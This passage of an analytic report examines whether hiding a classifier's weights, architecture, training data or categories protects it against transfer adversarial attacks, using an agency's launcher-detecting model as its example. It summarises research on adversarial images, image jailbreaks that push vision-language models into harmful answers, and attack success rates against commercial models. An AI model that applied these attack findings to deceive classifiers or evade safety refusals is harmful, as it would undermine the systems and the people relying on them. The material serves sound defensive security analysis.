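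An agency could also harden its model so that it relies less on fragile patterns, though it would lose some clean accuracy because those patterns are useful. If they were the whole explanation, adversarial examples built on hardened models should transfer badly. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the opposite. They trained hardened versions of 36 architectures and compared a selection of them with the usual unhardened versions, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and with no pixel changed by more than 16 steps out of 255. The figures are the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so a lower number means a more successful attack:

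| Surrogate | Hardened targets | Unhardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Unhardened | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Hardened models apparently also share the sturdier patterns they rely on, which an adversary can exploit. The right-hand column conflicts with the CIFAR-10 results of Fenaux and colleagues, in which unhardened surrogates did much more damage to unhardened targets. The two teams used different images and attacks, and either difference could explain the conflict. They agree about the left-hand column, so an agency that hardens its classifier should expect a competent adversary to practice on hardened surrogates.

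### Gradients that point the same way

Shared patterns explain why transfer happens but not how much to expect. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) derives an estimate of the amount from the gradient of the loss. The gradient lists, for each pixel, how fast the model's loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Here *g*ₛ is the surrogate's gradient and *g*ₜ is the target's, both for the same image.

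An adversary who can make a change of total size ε gets the most from it on the surrogate by moving every pixel in proportion to *g*ₛ. For small changes, the target's loss then rises by approximately

ε ‖*g*ₜ‖ cos θ,

where ‖*g*ₜ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access the adversary would follow *g*ₜ itself, and the loss would rise by ε ‖*g*ₜ‖. The transfer attack therefore does cos θ times the damage of the white-box attack.

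If the cosine between the gradients is 0.5, secrecy halves the damage. The adversary can restore the full damage by making the alteration twice as large, while the approximation holds. For the launcher's owner, that might mean a bolder pattern on the netting, which is a drawback only if an analyst would notice it. If the gradients are at right angles, the cosine is zero and a larger change of the same kind doesn't help.

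Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits and Android malware, with an adversary who could not query the target and trained surrogates on separate examples. In the digit tests, the cosine tracked the share of white-box damage that the transfer attack achieved. Simple surrogates tended to work better than complicated ones. A complicated model's loss has many bumps specific to its training sample, and an adversary can waste effort on a bump that the target doesn't have. The models were small by current standards, so the geometry is a better guide to current models than the scores are.

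The agency can measure the cosine by comparing its classifier's gradients with those of the popular public models, which the adversary can't do without the target. The comparison is quick because it doesn't require running any attacks, and it could give the agency a rough idea of how much protection secrecy provides. The agency can also shrink ‖*g*ₜ‖ by training a smoother model, which reduces the damage whether or not the weights leak.

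### Two networks that compute the same function

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that an agency's model isn't necessarily safe just because it works differently inside. The proof concerns a network's internal representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

Let network A turn an image *x* into a representation φ(*x*), a list of *H* numbers, and then into an output by taking a weighted sum:

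A(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*).

Network B scrambles the representation with an invertible matrix *Q*, so that it stores *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) instead. Its final weights are *Q*ᵀ*w*, which exactly undo the scrambling:

B(*x*) = (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · *QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*) = A(*x*).

The two networks can have very different weights and still give the same output for every image, including altered ones. In that case B(*x* + δ) = A(*x* + δ), so any disguise that deceives A also deceives B.

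Now suppose that someone could reach inside and add δ to the representation itself. A's output would change by *w* · δ. B's output would become

(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) + δ) = A(*x*) + *w* · (*Q*δ),

a change of *w* · (*Q*δ). The harm is the same only if *w* · (*Q*δ) = *w* · δ, which means that the two representations have to line up in the direction that matters.

Suppose network A stores two numbers, the length of the vehicle and the brightness of the ground, and uses only the length. Network B stores them in the opposite order and also uses only the length. Disguising the vehicle's length in the image misleads both networks. Subtracting from the first stored number misleads A, but in B it changes the brightness, which B does not use.

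Gupta and colleagues then let *Q* be a random rotation (or reflection) and choose the δ that harms A most for its size, which points along *w*. The harm to B, as a fraction of the harm to A, is

*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖²,

the cosine of the angle between *w* and a randomly rotated copy of it. *R* behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in *H* dimensions. The squares of the *H* coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/*H*, and for large *H* the average size of *R* is about √(2/(π*H*)). Half the time *R* is negative, and the change that was meant to harm B pushes its output the other way.

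With *H* = 4,096, a common size in language models, the average size of *R* is about 1.2%. The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with dimension, but its own formula gives a slower decline, in which four times as many dimensions halve the average. What falls exponentially is the chance of a large effect:

Pr(|*R*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−(*H* − 1)*t*²/2).

For *H* = 4,096, the chance that B suffers even a tenth of the harm is below three in a billion.

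By the same arithmetic, ordinary transfer is surprising. A standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If two classifiers' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine of the angle between them would typically be around 0.002, and a transfer attack would achieve almost nothing.

To see whether real classifiers behave like A and B, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, ten times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Each network reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers took 20 images from one category and looked for a single alteration that would make a network assign them to another chosen category. They developed each alteration on one, three, five or seven of the networks, then tested it on others. They altered the images in some tests and the output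 of an internal layer in others.

The altered images deceived the unseen networks about as often as they deceived the networks used to build them, or slightly less often. Alterations to internal layers worked on the networks they were built for but almost never on the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks hadn't diverged much yet. Using more networks made no apparent difference, and larger alterations worked better on the original networks but no better on the others.

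This is a small experiment on easy pictures, but it comes close to isolating the effect of secret weights, because the adversary knew everything else. Keeping the weights secret gave almost no protection. The launcher's owner can only alter what the satellite sees, and that kind of change carries over to unseen models.

The proof makes the strong assumption that A and B agree on every possible image, including deceptive ones. Two real classifiers can agree on all ordinary launchers and still disagree about disguised ones. The shared patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues make the assumption plausible, and Demontis and colleagues' cosine roughly measures how nearly it holds for a given pair. Hiding a model's weights therefore does little to protect it if it has learned nearly the same function as the public models. It is protected only to the extent that it has learned something different.

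### Whether capable models become more alike

It may be getting harder to train a model that learns something different from other models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical picture of the world. They took 78 vision models, listed the images each model places closest to a given image, and measured how much the lists overlapped. The models that did well on more tasks had more overlap with one another.

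"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves less room for variety. If all this is right, an agency that improves its secret model also makes it more like the best public models, so an adversary can more easily rehearse a deception on those.

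Huh and colleagues discuss exceptions that favor an intelligence agency. Models can't converge if they have access to fundamentally different information, which might apply to a classifier that works on radar images when the public models were trained only on photographs. A model with one narrow purpose, such as detecting launchers, may also find shortcuts that a general model wouldn't.

The convergence is also weaker than the name suggests. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using pictures and their captions, and found an overlap of at most 0.16 out of 1, where unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) then showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some popular similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that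 they no longer matched the pictures, measured the scores again, and counted only similarity above that level.

After this correction, much of the apparent convergence disappeared. Linear CKA, a widely used score, compares the arrangement of all the images at once, and its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better models increasingly match in which things they represent as alike, but not in how far apart they represent them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of score differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

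High similarity between models needn't come from learning, either. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of how similar models' internal representations are, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the similarity came from the shared architecture, and training made the models less alike.

These scores describe how a model arranges ordinary inputs. They don't measure transfer directly, because an adversarial example depends on how a model responds to a small, carefully chosen change to an input. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) hypothesizes that jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, are more likely to transfer between language models whose lists of neighbours overlap more.

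A high CKA score can be quite misleading about whether a change made inside one model will work inside another. CKA ignores rotation, so networks A and B would get a perfect score if *Q* were a rotation, even though an internal change to one would hardly ever work on the other. Gupta and colleagues found something similar in real language models, using jailbreaks built from strings of numbers that enter the model directly instead of as words. These jailbreaks failed on independently developed models, although some pairs of those models had CKA scores as high as 0.99. They often worked between 13 versions of one Llama model (the original and 12 checkpoints from further training). The representations in these versions pointed in almost the same directions, with an average cosine above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

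*AnchorRep* (2026) proposes to defend language models by pushing their representations away from those of other models. Gupta and colleagues' argument implies that this will stop altered inputs only if it changes what the model computes, because merely rotating the representation would leave every such attack working.

### Images that failed to transfer

In one well-documented case, altered images mostly didn't work on models other than the ones they were built for. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 models that answer questions about pictures, the kind an agency might use to summarise imagery. Every image worked on the model it was built for, and almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared a vision or language component. Building one image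 against eight models at once didn't help.

The exceptions were nearly identical models. When models began with the same components and differed only in extra training data, a jailbreak image raised the rate of harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built for. An image built on eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as one built on the target itself. But if the developers had trained the connector, the part that translates the vision component's output for the language component, in a separate first stage, even an image built on eight such models failed.

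Gupta and colleagues think the failures occur because each model's connector translates pictures in its own way, so an altered picture reaches the language component much as an internal change would. They built text jailbreaks on pairs of these models and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, so the models were not simply immune to transfer. When they bypassed the connector and altered the numbers it passes on, the attack did transfer.

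This is good evidence that the connector matters, but it fits the proof only loosely. Pictures are inputs, so if two of these models computed the same function of pictures, an altered picture that deceived one would also deceive the other. A simpler explanation is that the connectors make the models compute different functions of altered pictures, even when the models describe ordinary pictures similarly.

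Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another possibility. An image has so many adjustable pixels that the search may always find a solution that works only on the models under attack. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, which is what one would expect if the eight models barely constrained the search. In that case, the failures to transfer reflect the method of attack, and a better method might succeed. The researchers are careful not to rule out transferable images.

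They also set themselves a hard task, because each image had to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues note that other researchers have made altered images transfer between vision-language models when the aim was narrower, such as one particular wrong output. The launcher's owner also has a narrow aim, to make the launcher pass for a lorry. An agency that builds on public components could retrain the connector for far less than the price of a whole model. On this evidence, retraining might stop a jailbreak image, but it would be rash to assume that it would also stop an image altered for that narrower aim.

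## How much hidden weights and architectures protect

Companies that sell AI models keep the weights and architectures of their best ones secret, which provides a natural test of how well secrecy protects a model. Outsiders who want to deceive such a model without querying it have to develop their attack on a different one. If the secrecy protected models well, images designed to deceive public models would rarely deceive commercial ones.

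### Deceiving closed commercial models

In practice they deceive them more often than not. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, started with pairs of unrelated pictures. They altered the first picture of each pair until five openly available image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into lists of numbers, represented it much like the second. No pixel value changed by more than 16 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. In August 2026 they showed 1,000 of the altered pictures to each of five recent commercial models and asked for a short description. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, with a wide spread:

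| Target model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

An attack counted as a success only if the target described the altered picture in roughly the way it described the second one. This is harder than making a model err in any way, and it is close to the goal of the launcher's owner, who wants it to pass for a lorry. GPT-4o, an older commercial model, scored the similarity of each pair of descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 was enough.

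A stricter pass mark would have produced much lower figures. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, ran nearly the same test in May 2026 with a different attack and reported results for several pass marks. Against Claude 4.7, the success rate fell from 76.5% at a mark of 0.5 to 49.6% at 0.7 and 30.7% at 0.8. Against GPT-5.4, it fell from 60.8% to 31.8% and then 17.7%. Under the scoring instructions, two descriptions scored 0.5 to 0.7 if they had the same subject but differed in perspective or left out details. The looser mark is probably the right one here, because the launcher's owner needs the model to report a lorry but doesn't care which one.

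Some newer models resist attacks better than their predecessors, but others resist them less well. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 92.5% of the time against GPT-4o but 60.8% against the later GPT-5.4. Its success rate fell from 81.3% to 70.2% between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1, but rose from 69.2% to 76.5% between Claude 4.6 and Claude 4.7. Jia and colleagues' results were also mixed. Their attack succeeded 69.6% of the time against GPT-5.5 and less often against all three GPT-5.6 models. It succeeded 82.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and less often against Claude Opus 5, but its success rate was slightly higher against Gemini 3.7 Flash than against Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%). All these companies keep their weights secret, so secrecy can't explain the differences between versions, which must come from what the models learned or how they first process a picture.

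Jia and colleagues chose some settings of their attack by checking which ones worked best on six earlier models from the same three companies. The launcher's owner would get no such feedback from an agency's model. This advantage looks modest, because changing one of these settings moved average success only between 79.3% and 85.5% on a small sample. Nobody outside the companies can run the same attack with access to the weights, so there is no way to calculate how much secrecy reduced its success. Even if secrecy caused every failure, hidden weights and architectures stopped only a third of the attempts.

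Jia and colleagues also tried their attack on six open models. It succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the six earlier commercial ones. This gap of 11 points is poor evidence for the value of secrecy, because the researchers didn't use the open targets' weights either. Two of the open targets belong to the same family, InternVL3, as one of the surrogates, and that similarity could easily produce a gap of this size.

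Attacks on hidden models have improved quickly, which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on secrecy. Jia and colleagues ran eight methods against the same six commercial models. Two methods that other researchers presented in 2025 succeeded less than 1% of the time. Another from that year reached 34.8%, the best competing method from early 2026 reached 58.9%, and the new attack reached 75.0%. These gains did not require anyone to steal the models. An agency that tested its classifier against only the two weakest methods would have concluded that secrecy worked almost perfectly.

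Hidden preprocessing helped somewhat. Jia and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning the altered pictures before they reached the commercial models. On a sample of 100 pairs per model, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best method, a network trained to restore clean images, reduced it to 58.7%. The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the cleaning, and similar defences largely failed in tests by Uesato and colleagues once the attacker adapted to them.

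### Error rates for 181 classifiers

Image classifiers allow a more controlled test, because researchers can choose the targets and know exactly what they hid. Fenaux and colleagues measured how often each target mislabelled an image, including the images it would have mislabelled anyway. They allowed changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 steps for ImageNet, half and a quarter of what the attacks on commercial models used. They never used a surrogate as its own target. The published summary by Fenaux and colleagues gives these average error rates over the nine attacks:

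| Target | No attack | Attack from unhardened surrogate | Attack from hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unhardened | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, unhardened | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, hardened | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

The averages include some weak attacks, one of which raised the error rate of unhardened ImageNet models by less than two points. An adversary who reads the literature would choose a strong one. The strongest attack on unhardened targets raised the error rate to 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 71.1% on ImageNet. The strongest on hardened targets raised it to 29.5% on CIFAR-10 and 36.5% on ImageNet.

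With the weights, an adversary can usually bring an unhardened model's accuracy close to zero. Without them, the best of the nine attacks left unhardened models with 29% accuracy on ImageNet and less than 2% on CIFAR-10. By this rough comparison, secrecy alone protected about three in ten photographs in ImageNet, the harder and more realistic collection, and almost none in CIFAR-10. A hardened ImageNet model whose weights were also secret still got about 64% right. The hardened models were about four points less accurate on clean images on average, but the two groups contained different architectures, so the hardening may not account for the whole difference.

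Experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest that an adversary without a hardened model's weights needs a larger alteration to deceive it. With full access, a change of up to 5 steps reduced the accuracy of three of their hardened targets to between 14% and 24%. Without access, an attack using hardened surrogates and a limit of 16 steps reduced the accuracy of hardened targets to 13.2% on average. The alteration therefore had to be perhaps three times as large, or less, since a limit somewhat below 16 might have matched the damage done by 5 steps with the weights. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different sets of images and slightly different versions of the attack. Tripling the alteration could make it visible on a digital image, though a bolder pattern may not matter on a launcher that already has netting over it.

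Fenaux and colleagues found that an adversary hardly needs to know how strongly a target model has been hardened. They took ten hardened CIFAR-10 models, ranging from the weakest to the strongest under direct attack, and used each as a surrogate against all the other hardened models. The surrogate's strength poorly predicted how well its adversarial examples transferred. An adversary who correctly guesses that the target is hardened can therefore use almost any hardened surrogate.

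Many earlier studies made hardened targets look safer than they are because they used only unhardened surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an unhardened surrogate raised a hardened target's error rate by 4.6 points, while the best from a hardened surrogate raised it by 17.2. A vendor's claim that a secret, hardened model resists transfer attacks therefore means little if the vendor tested the model only with unhardened surrogates.

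### The value of hiding one fact

Fenaux and colleagues also calculated what an agency gains by concealing whether its model is hardened. They treat the choice as a game. The defender picks a hardened or an unhardened model, the attacker picks a hardened or an unhardened surrogate, and the attacker's score is the target's error rate. For one of the nine attacks, VNI-FGSM, the scores on ImageNet are:

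| | Unhardened target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Unhardened surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces its choice, the attacker picks the matching surrogate. The error rate would then be 58.16% for an unhardened target and 36.41% for a hardened one, so the defender should harden the model.

Now suppose that the defender keeps quiet and uses an unhardened model with probability *q*. An attacker with an unhardened surrogate expects an error rate of

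58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*),

and one with a hardened surrogate expects

34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*).

The defender does best when both surrogates give the same error rate, so that the attacker gains nothing by switching. The rates are equal when 29.72*q* = 6.40, or *q* ≈ 21.5%, and the error rate is then 36.07%. By the same method, the attacker should use an unhardened surrogate about 5.3% of the time. Hiding the choice reduces the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

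The nine attacks and two image collections make 18 such games. Secrecy was worth between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of them. It made no difference in the other seven, including the CIFAR-10 game for this same attack, because the defender's best strategy is always to harden, and the attacker can work that out without a leak. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose the attack as well as the surrogate, secrecy was worth 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

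The paper concludes that transparency can damage security, which is true, but only by half a point. To gain that half point through secrecy, an agency would have to run an unhardened classifier about a fifth of the time. If the adversary found out which model was running on one of those days, the error rate would be 58% instead of 36%.

The game measures only the value of hiding whether the target is hardened. The weights are secret in all four cells of the table, so the result doesn't show that secrecy in general is worth a fraction of a point. The game also assumes that the attacker reasons perfectly. A real adversary might assume, out of habit, that the target is unhardened. Against a hardened ImageNet target, this mistake would reduce the error rate from 36.41% to 30.01%, so the agency would gain more than six points by saying nothing. The agency can hope for such a mistake but shouldn't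 plan on one, because the relevant research is public.

### Hardening against the adversary's own surrogates

If an adversary will develop its attacks on public models, the agency can use those models to prepare its defence. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposes training a model on adversarial examples built against a few public models. This is meant to stop only adversaries who lack the defended model's weights. Ordinary hardening uses adversarial examples built against the model itself, which prepares it for an adversary who has its weights but makes it much less accurate on unaltered inputs.

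To test PubDef, the researchers combined 24 public models with 11 attacks, which made 264 transfer attacks in all. They assumed that the adversary would use whichever one worked best against the target. The results on ImageNet were:

| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst of 264 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 80.4% | 0% |
| Conventionally hardened | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

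PubDef lowered clean accuracy by less than two points and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 63.0%. When the researchers attacked such a model directly using its weights, its accuracy fell to 0%.

These results seem to show that keeping weights secret adds 63 points to the score of a model hardened against the available surrogates, but does not help an unhardened model, which scores 0% either way. Both the 0% and the 36.2% need careful interpretation.

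The conventionally hardened target was a ResNet-50 that other researchers had released in 2020, and the list of 24 public surrogates includes a hardened ResNet-50 from the same work. If these are the same model, as they appear to be, then the adversary in that test had the target's weights, and 36.2% is the score of a hardened model after a leak. An ordinary ResNet-50 is also on the list, so the unhardened target may have been attacked using an identical or very similar model. Fenaux and colleagues, who used separate models as surrogates and targets, found that unhardened ImageNet models retained about 29% accuracy under the best attack. These results support a weaker form of the lesson, that secret weights give some protection to an unhardened model and a good deal more to a suitably hardened one.

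The correction also changes the choice between the two kinds of hardening. With its weights secret, the conventionally hardened model would have scored between 36.2% and its clean accuracy of 63.0% under attack. Let *q* be the probability that the adversary has the weights. PubDef's average accuracy under attack is 63.0(1 − *q*)%, because its accuracy falls to zero if the weights leak. If the conventional model scores 36.2% whether or not its weights leak, PubDef is better as long as *q* is below about 43%. If the conventional model would score close to 63.0% while secret, it is at least as good as PubDef under attack at any *q*. PubDef has a firmer advantage on images that haven't been altered to deceive it, where it labels 78.6% correctly, compared with 63.0% for the conventional model. That could easily decide the choice for an agency that sees thousands of undisguised vehicles for every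 disguised one.

PubDef held up surprisingly well against surrogates it had not trained on. The ImageNet version trained against only three public models and one attack. It was 70.6% accurate against those and 63.0% accurate against the most damaging of the rest. But it mattered which models PubDef trained against. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four types by training method: normal training, two kinds of hardening, and training to resist ordinary image corruption such as blur. On CIFAR-10, leaving out one of these types reduced PubDef's accuracy under attack by as much as 31.7 points.

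Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that the adversary couldn't train its own model, which is a serious weakness against a state. They acknowledge that a determined and well-funded attacker probably could. The launcher's owner could train a surrogate of a type not found among public models, and the agency would have no similar model to train against. The attacks in the test also date from 2023 or earlier, and the record against commercial models suggests that newer attacks would work better.

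One small experiment in the same paper compares hardening with hiding which model is in use. The defender had four models, each hardened against a different public surrogate, and picked one at random for every image. The adversary knew how likely each model was to be picked, but not which one was. When both sides played optimally, accuracy was 73.0%. Hardening alone, using a single model trained against all four surrogates, gave an accuracy of 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the surrogate.

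### Hidden architectures

Most image models belong to one of two families. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture to detect local details, then combines them to recognize whole objects. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. If adversarial examples made for one family seldom fooled the other, an agency could gain a lot by concealing which one it used.

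How well an attack transfers between architecture families depends partly on the attack method. In tests by Awad and colleagues, a standard older attack transferred poorly between the families. A newer attack transferred much better by averaging the surrogate's gradients over a series of images running from black to full brightness. Some of the protection that an unfamiliar architecture appeared to provide was therefore due to a limitation of the older method.

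Surrogates still work better when their architecture is closely related to the target's. Even without hardening, small versions of three designs (DenseNet, EfficientNet and the vision transformer) produced adversarial examples that worked well on larger versions of the same design. EfficientNet surrogates also worked on MobileNetV3, which borrows parts of the EfficientNet design. An agency that uses an unhardened model with a well-known architecture therefore has some reason to keep the architecture secret.

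Hardened surrogates make this secret less valuable. When both surrogate and target were hardened, convolutional targets kept only 9.0% accuracy against attacks built on convolutional surrogates, and transformers kept 12.0% against attacks built on transformers. Hardened surrogates also did more damage than unhardened ones when the surrogate and target came from different families. Awad and colleagues suggest that hardening directs a model towards the parts of an object that people would also notice, such as an ostrich's head and legs, and away from the texture of its feathers. Different architectures are more likely to respond alike to those parts than to texture. Their evidence is a handful of example images, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

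Sitawarin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their 24 surrogates included many convolutional networks and transformers, but how developers had trained a surrogate affected the defence more than its architecture did. If this holds generally, an agency that can keep only one of the two secret should choose the training method.

It is less clear how much secrecy protects models that describe pictures in words. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, note that many studies of these models assumed that the target used the same encoder as the surrogate, or a very similar one. To compare which parts of a picture different encoders rely on, they took the most important fifth of the patches for each encoder and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.156 for one pair of encoders and 0.095 for another. Two random selections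 of a fifth would score about 0.11, so the overlap was close to chance. This should make transfer difficult, since an alteration concentrated on the patches one encoder relies on may miss those that matter for another. But the researchers concentrated the alteration on the parts of the picture that matter most to a written description of it, and this transferred better than earlier attacks on encoders, including to commercial models.

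An adversary that doesn't know the architecture can also hedge by building each image against several surrogates at once. Both recent attacks on commercial models do this, using the same five encoders. How much the variety contributes is hard to tell because the stronger attacks also differ from the weaker ones in other ways. How an attack combines its surrogates has some effect. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 80.0% of the time when all five counted equally and 85.5% when it kept adjusting how much each one counted.

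Other results are less favourable to ensembles. Sitawarin and colleagues built attacks on groups of four surrogates, one of each training type. The best of these attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it was slightly less effective than the best single-surrogate attack, which left PubDef with 88.6%. The test was hard because this PubDef model had trained against one surrogate of each of the same four types. Rather different experiments by Gupta and colleagues and by Schaeffer and colleagues also showed no benefit from adding surrogates. An agency can't assume that an unusual architecture will defeat an adversary with several surrogates, but the evidence that ensembles close the gap between families is weaker than their popularity suggests.

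### Whether hardened surrogates are better against ordinary targets

Fenaux and colleagues and Awad and colleagues disagree about which surrogates do more damage to unhardened targets. Fenaux and colleagues found that unhardened surrogates do more damage on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so the choice of image collection doesn't explain the disagreement. This leaves an agency that has decided against hardening its model, perhaps to preserve clean accuracy, unsure which kind of surrogate is the greater threat.

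The results most likely conflict because the studies set different limits on the size of the alteration. Awad and colleagues hardened their models against changes of up to 2 steps, then attacked with changes of up to 16. A lightly hardened surrogate offers no real resistance to changes that large, so the attack can find alterations that thoroughly mislead it, and these apparently also mislead other models. Fenaux and colleagues attacked ImageNet models with changes of up to 4 steps, the limit used in the public ranking of hardened models. A strongly hardened surrogate can withstand many changes of that size, which leaves the attack with few alterations that might mislead other models.

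One of Fenaux and colleagues' results supports this explanation. Their LGV attack first trains the surrogate further, in a way that probably removes some of its hardening. With hardened surrogates, LGV raised the error rate of unhardened ImageNet targets to between 46% and 56%, while none of the other eight attacks raised it above 35%. On CIFAR-10, LGV reached 95.5% with the most strongly hardened surrogate. Attacks built on a surrogate that has lost part of its hardening seem to transfer almost as well as those built on an ordinary one, and perhaps better under a looser limit.

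Awad and colleagues' ordinary surrogates may also have been weak. They were small models from four families, used against larger models from a wider range. The error rate they produced was only about ten points higher than Fenaux and colleagues' average, even though the limit was four times as large. A hardened surrogate could outperform them without being especially good. Running both sets of surrogates with the same attacks at several limits would distinguish between these explanations.

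For the launcher's owner, the larger limits on pixel changes are probably more relevant. Paint and netting can change a vehicle's appearance by far more than 4 steps out of 255, and the agency has no unaltered picture of the same vehicle for comparison. The owner also doesn't need to know which kind of surrogate works better, since it can prepare disguises on both and keep those that deceive the most models. An agency that tests its classifier against disguises made with only one kind will underestimate the risk.

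## How much private training data and private categories protect

An agency can also keep its training data and its list of categories private. If models share mistakes because they learn from similar data, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, hiding the data should protect a model better than hiding its weights.

The results against commercial models suggest that private training data offer limited protection. The companies that make those models keep most of their training data private, yet Jia and colleagues' altered images still deceived the models more than half the time. Private data can protect a model only if it learns something from them that it wouldn't learn from the adversary's data.

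### An advantage that earlier studies gave the attacker

Researchers usually test whether attacks transfer between models pretrained on the same public dataset, such as ImageNet. This is convenient, but Richards and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that it assumes a strange adversary, who has all the target's training images and knows all its categories but doesn't know its weights.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) had reported in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on different data if both perform the same task. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gave the example of two classifiers that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s using different parts of one collection and ended up with similar weights. He also warned that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data "relies somewhat on luck".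 But Richards and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how an attack's success changes with the amount of training data the two models share.

The assumption that the attacker has some of the target's data is still in use. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes a standard surrogate attack as one where the adversary can obtain part of the target model's training or validation data and see the model's predictions. The launcher's owner can't obtain that data or see those predictions.

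### Varying the overlap

In the experiments by Richards and colleagues, the adversary could not query the target and had only one attempt to deceive it. The surrogate had the target's exact architecture, so the two models differed mainly in their data and categories. Each model trained on half of the available pictures, and the overlap between the two halves ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers also varied how many categories the models shared. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories, each model learned 50, and the two had anywhere from a few to all 50 in common. The researchers tested five levels of each kind of overlap, for 25 combinations. They trained a new surrogate and target for each combination and ran it five times.

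They measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared categories. The table gives the correlation between success and each kind of overlap, where 1 means that the two rise in step and −1 means that one falls as the other rises:

| Image collection | Shared data | Shared categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
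| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Attacks succeeded more often when the models shared more data on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which each have 100 categories, as one would expect, but less often on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, attacks also worked better when the attacker's model shared fewer categories with the target. On Mini-ImageNet, accuracy fell by 35 points when the models shared half the categories and three-quarters of the data, more than in any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues say they can't explain these patterns.

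The 0.82 correlation shows how consistently success rose with overlap, but not by how much, so an agency can't use it to work out how many launchers its private data would save. The attacks were also unusually strong. They could change each pixel by up to 0.3, about 76 steps out of 255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do. Most of the attacks on hidden weights used limits between 4 and 16 steps.

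On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results varied more from run to run when the models shared fewer categories. The experimental design may explain some of this, because results with very few shared categories depended heavily on which categories those were. The launcher's owner has much the same problem, since it cares about one or two categories and doesn't know how the agency has defined them.

Richards and colleagues then hardened both the surrogate and the target. On Mini-ImageNet, hardened targets were up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than ordinary ones, and they did worst relative to ordinary ones when the surrogate and target shared few categories. The amount of shared data made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.01). The researchers think hardening prepares a model for attacks that resemble its own data and categories, but that a hardened model performs poorly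 against attacks built on different ones.

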